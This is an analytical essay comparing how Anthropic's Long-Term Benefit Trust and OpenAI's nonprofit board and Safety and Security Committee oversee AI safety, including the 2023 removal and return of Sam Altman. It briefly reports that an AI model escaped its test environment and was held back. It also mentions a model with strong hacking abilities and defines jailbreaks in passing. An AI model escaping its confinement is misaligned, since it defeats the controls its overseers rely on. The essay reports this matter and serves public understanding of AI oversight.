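The current trustees seem well suited to the first job. They have led large institutions, and people of their standing can resign in protest at little risk to themselves. They are less well prepared for the second job, though they can hire advisers and question Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic's own description of the trust supports the criticism. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), the trust is intended to have trustees with expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". Fontaine covers national security, Bernanke public policy and Shah social enterprise. No trustee clearly covers AI safety, the first field listed, unless Stubbs's scientific background counts.

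One seat was still empty when Anthropic sold its shares in November. Appointing an alignment researcher or a specialist in testing models to it would answer much of Mowshowitz's criticism without removing anyone. The trustees could also make it a full-time position, since Shah and Fontaine both run large organisations and cannot spend most of their week on Anthropic.

### The directors the trust elected

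| Director | Elected | Background | Main reason given for the choice | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | May 2024 | Co-founder and chief executive of Confluent, a data software company | Experience of building technology companies | Resigned in May 2026; seat empty in early October |
| Reed Hastings | May 2025 | Co-founder of Netflix; former director of Microsoft and Facebook | Leadership, philanthropy and interest in AI's effects on society | Lead independent director |
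| Chris Liddell | February 2026 | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; former White House official | Experience of governing large organisations | Safety and risk committee |
| Vas Narasimhan | April 2026 | Physician and chief executive of the drug company Novartis | Experience of bringing new technology to people safely and at scale | Safety and risk committee |

All four had run or helped run large companies, and none had worked in AI safety. Kreps and Hastings began as software engineers, so they could probably follow a technical briefing, but building reliable software is a different skill from judging whether a model might deceive its users. Kreps did not publicly give a conclusive reason for leaving, and loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest.

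The trust had only three members when it chose each of these directors. The trustees were Shah, Bahl and Robinson when Kreps and Hastings joined the board, and Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar when Liddell and Narasimhan joined. Christiano left the trust about a month before Kreps's appointment and may have had some part in that search. The trustees who made the other three choices all came from outside the field.

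The board also lost expertise in AI governance when Luke Muehlhauser left in 2024. He worked on the subject at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. The trust had not elected him.

There are good reasons to want directors like these. Anthropic's staff grew from roughly 300 in December 2023 to about 3,000 in May 2026, according to Palazzolo's organisation chart, *Anthropic* (2026). A company growing that fast can fail through poor controls as easily as through poor science. Liddell has run the finances of two very large companies, including General Motors when it sold shares to the public in 2010, and *Anthropic adds former Microsoft, GM executive Chris Liddell to board* (2026) links his appointment to Anthropic's preparations for its own share sale. But the trust had four seats to fill, so it could have combined that experience with safety expertise.

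### The founders know the most

Anthropic's co-founders have far more technical knowledge than the trustees and their directors. All seven came from OpenAI, as Palazzolo notes. Dario Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential early list of ways AI systems could cause accidents. Chris Olah helped create the field of interpretability, which studies what happens inside a neural network. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, both physicists by training, did early research on how models improve with size, and each has served as Responsible Scaling Officer. Tom Brown led the engineering of GPT-3, one of OpenAI's early language models. Daniela Amodei managed safety and policy teams at OpenAI, and Jack Clark worked on policy there.

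At least five of the seven founders therefore have technical backgrounds in AI, and two of them, Dario Amodei and Olah, are well known for safety research. Few companies have founders with more of the technical skill needed to understand their product's dangers.

Only the two Amodeis sit on the board, however, and both are executives. When directors discuss whether a model is safe, the one who knows most about the subject is usually the chief executive, whose decisions they are supposed to check. He also has a large financial interest. At the offer price of $83, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion, and each founder would keep about $4 billion after giving away the promised 80%.

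The founders' knowledge may well make Anthropic's decisions better, but it also makes them harder for anyone else to check. If Amodei tells the board that a worrying test result is harmless, the other directors need someone who can tell them if he is wrong. That person could be a trustee, a director or an outside reviewer, but should not report to him.

### The safety and risk committee

Liddell and Narasimhan were the only members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee when the company filed in October, according to KSL. The trust elected both, so neither owes his seat to the founders. But by then Liddell had been a director for only eight months and Narasimhan for six.

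The committee helps oversee model safety but does not normally decide on releases. It has two members, Liddell and Narasimhan. If they disagreed over a risk report, neither would have a majority, and the matter would presumably go to the full board.

Liddell's experience is most relevant to internal controls. A finance chief relies on figures that other people produce, and learns to ask who checked them and who would benefit if they were wrong. A director can ask the same questions about test results, but the answers do not show which tests the company should have run.

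Narasimhan has spent much of his career in an industry organised around safety evidence, and he led drug development at Novartis before becoming its chief executive. According to Anthropic, Daniela Amodei said he had spent years getting powerful new technology to people safely and at scale, which Anthropic thinks about daily. Drug companies try a new medicine on a small group before a large one and decide beforehand which results would count as success. In large trials, independent committees can see results that the company cannot and recommend stopping early if patients are being harmed. Drug companies also routinely abandon products after years of work. A director used to these practices should find it natural to release a model to a few users first, or to cancel one that has already cost a great deal.

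Some of that experience does not carry over to AI. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator agrees that it works and is safe enough, so its chief executive can rely on an outside body to set the standard, whereas Anthropic largely sets its own. A drug's side effects mostly fall on patients who chose to take it, but an AI model could harm people who have never used it. Drugs also usually take around a decade to reach patients, while AI developers release new models every few months.

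Narasimhan has also seen how a company can mishandle safety evidence. In 2019, when he was chief executive, Novartis learned that staff at a subsidiary had manipulated some animal test data for Zolgensma, a gene therapy. The US Food and Drug Administration said the company knew about this before the agency approved the treatment but reported it only afterwards. The agency let the treatment stay on sale, and Novartis later promised to report credible concerns about such data within five working days. The episode could make Narasimhan a stricter overseer or a more forgiving one, but he at least knows how tempting it is to finish an internal investigation before telling anyone outside the company.

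The committee most obviously lacks someone who has tested AI models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR, a nonprofit that tests them, has questioned the methods behind a risk report. Liddell and Narasimhan could understand a criticism like that once METR had made it, but they would probably not have found the problem themselves.

### Four safety decisions

In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, argues that the real test of a company's public benefit comes when providing it requires a sacrifice. Four of Anthropic's decisions in 2025 and 2026 either required a sacrifice or relaxed a rule that could have required one.

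**Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025).** Anthropic released this model under stricter protections than it had used for any earlier one. It could no longer rule out that the model could substantially help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, though it had not established that the model could. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision and had to share it with the board and the trust before going ahead.

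The trust was at its weakest then, with three members, and Jay Kreps was the only director it had elected, because Hastings joined a few days after the release. Anthropic made one of its more cautious decisions when the trust had little control over the board, which suggests that management would have been cautious anyway.

**Refusing Chinese-controlled customers (September 2025).** Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei later cited this in defence of the company's record. This decision is the easiest to connect with a trustee's expertise, because Fontaine, a national security specialist, had joined the trust three months earlier. But Amodei had long argued for keeping advanced AI from China's government, so he hardly needed persuading, and Anthropic has not said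 whether Fontaine advised on the decision.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's earlier binding commitment to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models, as the blog post *The Filing* notes. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Another blog post, *Who Elected Anthropic*, quotes this passage and reads it as a promise that Anthropic would never stop unless its rivals did.

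If Anthropic followed its own rules, the board and the trust both had some part in this change, because the previous version required the board to approve any changes after consulting the trust. The trustees' advice is unknown, and *The Filing* reports that they made no public comment.

Several of the people responsible for scrutinising the change were also new. Cuéllar had been a trustee for about a month, and Liddell a director for less than two weeks. Trust-elected directors held three of the six occupied seats, so they could have made the change difficult but not outvoted the other directors. None of the three trustees was an AI safety specialist, although the argument for dropping the pause depended on a hard judgment about how dangerous rivals' models were and how much safety research Anthropic would lose by pausing.

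In April, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports. The trustees may have asked for this in return for the lost commitment, or management may have offered it. Either way, the company relaxed a limit on itself and gave more power to trustees who would have to rely heavily on outside experts to use it.

**Restricting Mythos (2026).** In the same defence of the company's record, Amodei said Anthropic held back Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, for four months. This is probably the best evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety. A leading model can lose its advantage in weeks, and competitors could have used the delay to win customers. Stan (2026) also mentions in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* that the company once kept a model back after it escaped its test environment.

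Amodei publicly defended the delay, and Anthropic's policy gave him and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision. The company has not explained whether the trustees or the safety and risk committee asked for the delay, supported it or only heard about it. The delay shows that Anthropic's leaders sometimes put safety first, but it is weak evidence that the trust influences safety decisions, because founders with their background might have done the same at a company without one.

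In all four cases, outsiders cannot tell whether the trust agrees with management or always gives in to it. They could tell only if the two sides disagreed and the result became public, for example if trustees refused to approve a risk report or replaced a director who had accepted one. Neither has happened publicly.

The trustees may still have some influence in private. A person familiar with the matter told the journalist Cory Weinberg that they often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety. If so, executives have to explain risky plans to people who could change the majority of the board, and may drop some of those plans before anyone formally proposes them. This kind of influence is common in well-run organisations. It also leaves almost no trace, so the trust should not get full credit for Anthropic's cautious decisions or full blame for the change to the company's policy.

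### The Public Benefit Report

The trust's most prominent public statement on Anthropic's conduct is in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*. The company plans to release the report to the public every year, although Delaware law requires only a report to shareholders every two years. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith.

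The report assesses Anthropic against five goals. Two are to solve the technical problems of AI safety and to make safe practice universal, with the backing of law. The other three concern democracy and global stability, prosperity, and sharing AI's benefits. The company's assessment is twelve pages long and is followed by two pages of closing commentary from the trust.

The commentary gives the trustees a regular opportunity to address the public, which they did not have before. But its two pages have room only for an overall judgment of the year, not for an account of each important release. The trustees also write it for the company's own publication, after the company has chosen the goals and presented the evidence. Experts quoted in an Associated Press article carried by ABC News said more broadly that Anthropic has wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

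Anthropic has written that the trust has provided "impartial oversight" of its mission since early in the company's history. That claim would be much easier to check if the trust published how many risk reports it read each year, how often it asked for an outside review and whether it ever objected to a decision. It could do this without revealing anything about a model that would help an attacker or a competitor.

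### From trustee to executive

Anthropic relies on the trustees having no financial stake in the company to keep them independent. Cuéllar raised the question of how well this works when he left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. When he joined the trust in January, he was planning to return to Stanford University in July to lead a research centre and a scholarship programme.

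During Cuéllar's seven months as a trustee, the trust elected Liddell and Narasimhan to the board and chose Bernanke as a trustee. It also had a role in Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy. The trust had only three trustees for most of that time, so his vote mattered a lot. No public information suggests that he was discussing a job with the company when he took part in these decisions, but outsiders do not know when those discussions began.

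The larger concern is that his example might lead other trustees to hope for an executive job at Anthropic. Trustees receive no shares, but Weinberg reports that the position pays hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and an executive job could be worth far more. A trustee who hoped for one would have a reason to avoid upsetting the people who could offer it, even if nobody at the company ever mentioned the possibility.

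Other professions deal with this by making people wait. Since 2002, US law has in effect required a senior auditor to wait a year before taking a top finance job at a company whose accounts they audited. Whatever its terms, Anthropic's trust agreement did not make Cuéllar wait. Matheny, by contrast, had left the trust in 2023 to prevent a conflict of interest.

The move can also be seen more favourably, because Cuéllar knows what the trustees worry about and can now raise it with executives every day. He had also helped lead California's working group on advanced AI models, so Anthropic had an obvious reason to want him. But that experience made him the trustee with the most direct knowledge of policy for such models, and the trust lost that knowledge when he left.

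## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the removal of Sam Altman in 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, whereas Anthropic's trustees have never publicly opposed their company's chief executive. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The dispute was mainly about whether he had told the directors the truth, not whether a particular model was safe to release, though some of what they said he misreported concerned safety.

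### A board with full legal control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control to raise capital. Investors in this "capped-profit" company could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and the nonprofit would receive anything beyond that. Microsoft pledged $13 billion and held a minority stake, but had no seat on the board.

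OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit as the governing body for all of its activities. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so no investor could vote the directors out. The OpenAI nonprofit's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. This gave the board more direct control over the chief executive than Anthropic's trustees have, since the trustees can only choose directors and rely on them to act.

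The board had six members in November 2023.

| Director | Position | Knowledge of AI or AI policy | Part in the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Ran the company; not a researcher | Dismissed |
| Greg Brockman | President and chairman of the board | Software engineer and co-founder | Lost his board seat; had no say in the decision |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Leading AI researcher; jointly led a team on controlling future AI systems | Voted for it |
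| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | Experience of running a technology company | Voted for it |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | AI educator; not a researcher | Voted for it |
| Helen Toner | Strategy director at a Georgetown University research centre | AI policy and national security | Voted for it |

Of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, only Sutskever could have judged technical evidence about a model without help. Toner knew AI policy well. Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley were independent directors with no equity in OpenAI. Sutskever was an employee who owned a stake in the company and worked for Altman.

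The board had nine members earlier in 2023, but Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left for various reasons, and nobody replaced them. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, counts five of the nine as loyal to Altman, not including Sutskever. The four votes that removed Altman were a majority of the remaining six members but would have been one short of a majority of nine. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. Altman could probably have prevented his dismissal by filling the empty seats.

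### Five days in November

Sutskever first took his concerns to Toner. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he expected Altman to stop their discussions if he found out.

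Around noon on Friday, November 17, the board told Altman on a video call that he was fired, and announced it about half an hour later. The only reason given in the announcement was that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and it included no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman, whom the board had removed as chairman but planned to keep as president, resigned within hours, as did three senior researchers. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had known nothing about the plan.

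By Saturday, investors were pressing for Altman's return. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would not survive without him and that its collapse would defeat its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. He also recalled a call that weekend with Dario and Daniela Amodei about merging OpenAI into Anthropic, with Anthropic's leaders in charge. He opposed the idea, though the other directors were more receptive to it than he was, and the talks ended almost immediately.

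Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. The board instead replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Late that night Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new research team, as Fortune (2023) reported.

On Monday, 745 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them. Sutskever signed it too and publicly apologised for his part in the removal. The employees also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt a tender offer that would have let them sell some of their shares. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead the offer, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

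*The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing. Late on Tuesday, November 21, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman of a new three-member board, alongside the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to stay. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, according to OpenAI. The old board won some concessions. Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

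### What the directors were not told

In May 2024 Toner gave her fullest public account of the board's reasons. She said Altman had withheld information about the release of ChatGPT and about his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, puts the fund at $175 million. According to Mowshowitz, Altman described his ownership as temporary and for tax reasons. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* reports that Zilis, who was on the board when ChatGPT came out, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that she was upset Altman had launched it without involving the directors. She is the mother of several of Musk's children, so she was not a neutral witness, but she had left the board months before the removal and had no need to justify it.

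Toner also said Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. The most important of these was the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI–Microsoft panel that reviewed models before release. The panel was separate from the board of directors, which relied on others to report the panel's decisions.

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that this panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Toner later found that it had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes the India episode as one of the warning signs that led to his dismissal.

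The third episode concerned a model that Mowshowitz identifies as GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the model to skip the panel, and that she did not believe him. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's top lawyer denied giving this advice. He does not think skipping the review was unreasonable, but he considers lying about the lawyers' advice unacceptable.

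These episodes suggest that the directors could not rely on their main safety check, because they did not know when the company had used it. None of the episodes shows that a dangerous model reached the public, and Microsoft is partly responsible for the India test.

The directors were also responsible for some of the gaps in their knowledge. Nathan Labenz, an outside tester of GPT-4, wrote in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that the board had not tried the model before its early release and did not know about its jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Altman may have told the directors too little, but they could have asked to use GPT-4 themselves and learned things in an hour that no summary from management could have shown them.

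The directors probably turned against Altman mainly because he tried to remove one of them, Toner. In October 2023 she published a paper that praised Anthropic's approach to safety and implicitly criticised OpenAI's. The paper was part of the work that made her useful as an overseer, but it gave Altman a reason to want her off the board. By the directors' account, he told Sutskever that McCauley agreed Toner should go. McCauley had not said this. Sutskever thought the paper was close to inappropriate for a director and had at one point supported Toner's removal himself.

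### The WilmerHale review and OpenAI's reply

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to examine the events surrounding Altman's removal. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without warning important partners, carrying out a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

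According to the summary, the lawyers found that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because they were worried about the safety of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work or its finances. Taylor told reporters the same thing and added that the old board had acted in good faith (OODA Loop, 2024). This finding has been OpenAI's main answer to the former directors.

WilmerHale's published summary answers only part of what the directors alleged. Its conclusion concerns why they removed Altman, and Toner's account largely agrees that they did not do so to stop a product. The summary does not address whether Altman misreported the safety panel's approvals or whether any model skipped review. WilmerHale found that his conduct did not require removal, but a board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that falls well short of requiring it, so the finding is little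 evidence of whether the removal was wise.

The review's independence is also open to some doubt. Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding against him would have reopened the crisis they had come to settle. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to question their independence, but that he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. OpenAI published only its own summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the safety evidence.

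### Testimony under oath

Much of what is now public came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. Musk, a co-founder who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, claimed that its leaders had betrayed a charitable trust by turning it into a business. According to Fortune (2026), he sought to unwind the for-profit structure and have $150 billion paid to a charitable trust.

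Toner testified that the board had "no one single cause" for its decision, but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). McCauley described the same concerns, along with what she called repeated crises "stemming from Sam's behavior". She had joined the board in 2018 optimistic that its structure would resist pressure from investors. But that structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the directors informed, and she testified that the directors came to doubt whether they could trust what Altman told them (Piedmont Exedra).

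Murati's testimony supports the directors on candour but not on safety. She complained that Altman said different things to different people, and she said her issue with him was "about Sam creating chaos", not about safety. Sutskever linked candour and safety more closely. He testified that Altman's behaviour did not help OpenAI reach "any grand goal", and he counted building safe AGI among those goals, according to 97.9 WEVE.

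OpenAI's lawyers exposed weaknesses in the board's evidence when they questioned Sutskever at his deposition. He admitted that much of his memo rested on what Murati had told him, and that it had not occurred to him to check it with the other people involved. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the Deployment Safety Board. He said he had not changed his mind about any of the facts, but had learned the importance of firsthand knowledge.

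The trial did not settle which account was right. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of hearings and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* notes that the jurors therefore never weighed the merits. The judge had also warned the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

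The testimony still deserves more weight than anonymous press accounts, because the witnesses spoke under oath and faced hostile questions. But several had interests of their own. Musk owned a competing AI company, Murati had founded another, and the former directors had their reputations to defend. The claim that Altman gave colleagues conflicting accounts is the best supported, because people who disagreed about whether he should stay described the same behaviour.

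### Why the board lost

The directors still had their legal power when they gave in. The board had four members after Altman and Brockman lost their seats, so the other three could outvote Sutskever even after he changed sides. Nobody could force them to resign. They probably gave in because they expected to be left in charge of very little.

OpenAI's value lay mostly in its researchers, its models and the computers that ran them. Microsoft supplied the computing power and had secured access to OpenAI's intellectual property. Once it offered to hire the staff, it could have rebuilt much of the company outside the nonprofit's control. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, Nadella testified that Microsoft would still have had its own position in the technology if OpenAI had collapsed. He also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from going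 to Google or to Musk.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat believable because they could expect to carry on the same work under the same leaders. Otherwise, 745 people would have had to find new jobs or wait for Altman to raise money for a new company. The independent directors had no equity to bias their judgment, but the people whose cooperation they needed still had a lot of money at stake.

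The letter reflected fears about OpenAI's future as well as confidence in Altman. Murati wanted him back because she thought the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". According to a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Some employees who shared the board's concerns therefore had good reason to oppose Altman's removal.

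The board's silence made all of this worse. Much of the evidence against Altman came from Murati, yet The Law Reporters' *Former Tech Chief Accuses Altman of Sowing ‘Chaos’, Distrust Among Executives* recounts that she pressed the directors for a fuller explanation of his removal. Nadella could not get a clear answer either. Mowshowitz argues that the directors kept quiet largely to protect Murati, whose role would have been obvious if they had published examples. Meanwhile, McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were calling employees and describing the removal as an "evil coup". Staff had only a single vague sentence from the board to weigh against that account.

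A fuller explanation might have kept Murati and some of the other executives on the board's side. It is less clear that the staff would have supported the board. The share sale and Microsoft's offer would have been just as attractive to them, and many might have accepted that Altman misled people and still preferred him to a stranger.

Poor information from management does more to explain why the conflict began than why the board lost it. The nonprofit seems to have had nobody to gather information for its directors. GeekWire reports that Nadella said under cross-examination that he was not aware of any full-time employees there before March 2026. Directors who doubted Altman had to rely on executives who were willing to talk to them without his knowledge and had reasons to stay anonymous. A small staff reporting to the board could have obtained the safety panel's records directly and given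 the directors evidence they could show to others.

Technical knowledge mattered less than either of these. Toner could find out that the safety panel had approved one enhancement, not three, by checking its decisions, without understanding how GPT-4 worked. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said a board could not accept a chief executive who skipped a safety review and lied about it, even if the model proved safe. When Microsoft's lawyer objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology, Schizer replied that he did not need to in order to judge a nonprofit board's responsibilities. It seems that a board can decide whether to trust a chief executive without technical knowledge, but needs that knowledge to decide whether an unreviewed model is dangerous.

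### Whether the directors acted rightly

Mowshowitz gives the strongest defence of the removal. He argues that if Hagey's reporting is accurate, any responsible board would have voted the same way, and Altman's false claim about McCauley's views was enough by itself to justify removing him. A chief executive who misleads directors about one another to change the board's membership is undermining the only body that can dismiss him. Mowshowitz also rejects the story that safety advocates were trying to destroy OpenAI, which he thinks Altman's allies spread to discredit the board.

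Critics focus on how the directors handled the removal. Nadella called it "amateur city". Sutskever himself testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced in board matters. The directors removed a popular chief executive without completing an inquiry, making a public case against him, finding a successor who supported their decision or warning the company's largest investor. Some of this was hard to avoid, because Altman would probably have found out about an inquiry long enough to satisfy the staff, and could have organised against it. But the directors could have prepared an explanation in secret and, before announcing Murati's appointment, told her why they wanted her to take over.

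Mowshowitz accepts much of this criticism. The two views are compatible, since the directors had good reason to lose confidence in Altman but handled his removal badly. Inexperience is a serious failing in a safety overseer because a board that tries and fails to dismiss a chief executive can leave him stronger than before.

Toner's remark about destroying the company is harder to assess. The nonprofit had a duty to humanity, not to OpenAI's survival, so in principle its directors could have let the business fail if that made AI safer. Its failure in November 2023 probably would not have made AI safer, because the same people would have continued the same work at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's control. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but that these were not among them.

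OpenAI's case shows that a board with full legal control of an AI company can still fail to keep a chief executive out when the staff and main investor can leave together. It does not show whether safety experts make better decisions about releases, because the directors never tried to stop one. A board that delayed a model for three months and published its reasons might meet far less resistance than one that dismissed a founder without explanation, since employees may be more willing to accept a delay than to lose their leader.

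### The directors who replaced them

In March 2024 the new board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat. It also added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, chief executive of Instacart. OpenAI cited their experience of leading global organisations and dealing with regulators. None was an AI safety specialist, and Campbell testified that she worried the new directors did not have the "same kind of safety experience" as those who had left.

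Microsoft was an investor with no vote, but it had some influence over who joined OpenAI's nonprofit board, whose purpose was partly to resist investors. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI asked for his opinion of possible directors. He objected to two candidates because of their ties to competitors, and suggested Desmond-Hellmann. He pointed out that the board was free to ignore him.

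The board now had far more experience of running large organisations, and it created a whistleblower hotline and stricter conflict-of-interest rules. But it had lost Sutskever's technical knowledge and Toner's knowledge of AI policy. In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led the team on controlling future AI systems, left the company. Leike said management had not given the team the promised resources, and OpenAI then disbanded the team, as Fortune (2024) reported. The failed removal may have contributed to these departures, though Sutskever testified that he left because he had a new vision that better suited a new company.

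## The OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024, the month Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, its board created a Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The committee can now stop the release of a model, which Anthropic's trustees normally cannot do. The SSC's chair testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay, but OpenAI has not disclosed which models were involved or how long the delays lasted.

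### How the committee became independent

The committee initially included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it had to check. Its other members were Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman (OpenAI, 2024). None of the four specialised in AI safety. The committee began with a 90-day review of the company's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board.

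The board added specialists over the following months. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June 2024, and OpenAI (2024) stressed his cybersecurity experience when it appointed him. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, joined later that summer. In September, Altman and Taylor left the committee, Kolter became its chair, and OpenAI began to describe it as independent.

The table gives the members OpenAI named that September, along with Paul Christiano, who joined two years later.

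| Member | Background | Most relevant knowledge | Seat on the for-profit company's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University | AI safety, and how to test whether models hold up under attack | Observer only |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center; later worked on AI standards for the US government | Alignment research and model evaluation | Observer only |
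| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | Cybersecurity | Director |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Running a technology company | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Law and corporate governance | Director |

This committee has much more safety expertise than its counterpart at Anthropic, whose two members are a former finance chief and a drug company's chief executive. OpenAI has recruited Christiano, an alignment researcher who was one of Anthropic's first trustees. He left Anthropic's trust in 2024, and it has not replaced him.

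According to OpenAI, its leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major new models, and the committee and the full board can each delay a launch until the company has dealt with their concerns. Quartz reported that the committee examined the test results for o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, before its launch in September 2024. The briefings come from management, as they did in 2023, when the directors found that Altman had told them of safety approvals that a review panel had never given. However, Kolter and Christiano are much better placed than most directors to notice when a briefing leaves something out.

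### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI nearly removed its nonprofit from safety decisions. In December 2024 it proposed to turn its business into a typical public benefit corporation (PBC), with a separate nonprofit that would give money away. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, notes that this nonprofit would have had no explicit connection to AI safety or security. The attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed the company to change the plan, and in 2025 it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

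When the new structure took effect in late October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation received a $130 billion stake, about 26% of the company, and Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

The Foundation's control comes from its Class N stock, a special class of shares with the sole right to appoint the company's directors, not from that 26%. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell all its other shares and still choose the board. The Foundation can also remove directors, but neither state's published terms describe that power as exclusive, so other shareholders might have it too.

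The Class N stock resembles the Class T stock held by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Unlike the LTBT, which gains nothing when Anthropic's value rises, the OpenAI Foundation gains a great deal when OpenAI's value rises, because most of what it can give to charity depends on OpenAI's share price. *Update* (2026), a later review by Not For Private Gain, estimates that the Foundation's stake fell to about 22.3% if OpenAI issued only new shares when it raised $122 billion in March 2026. At that round's price, the stake would still have been worth about $190 billion. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times, gives a lower figure for December.

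On the $190 billion estimate, a delay that cut OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the Foundation about $1.9 billion. Its directors would not lose that money personally, but they could still have a strong reason to care about profit, because it could pay for medical research.

### What the two states required

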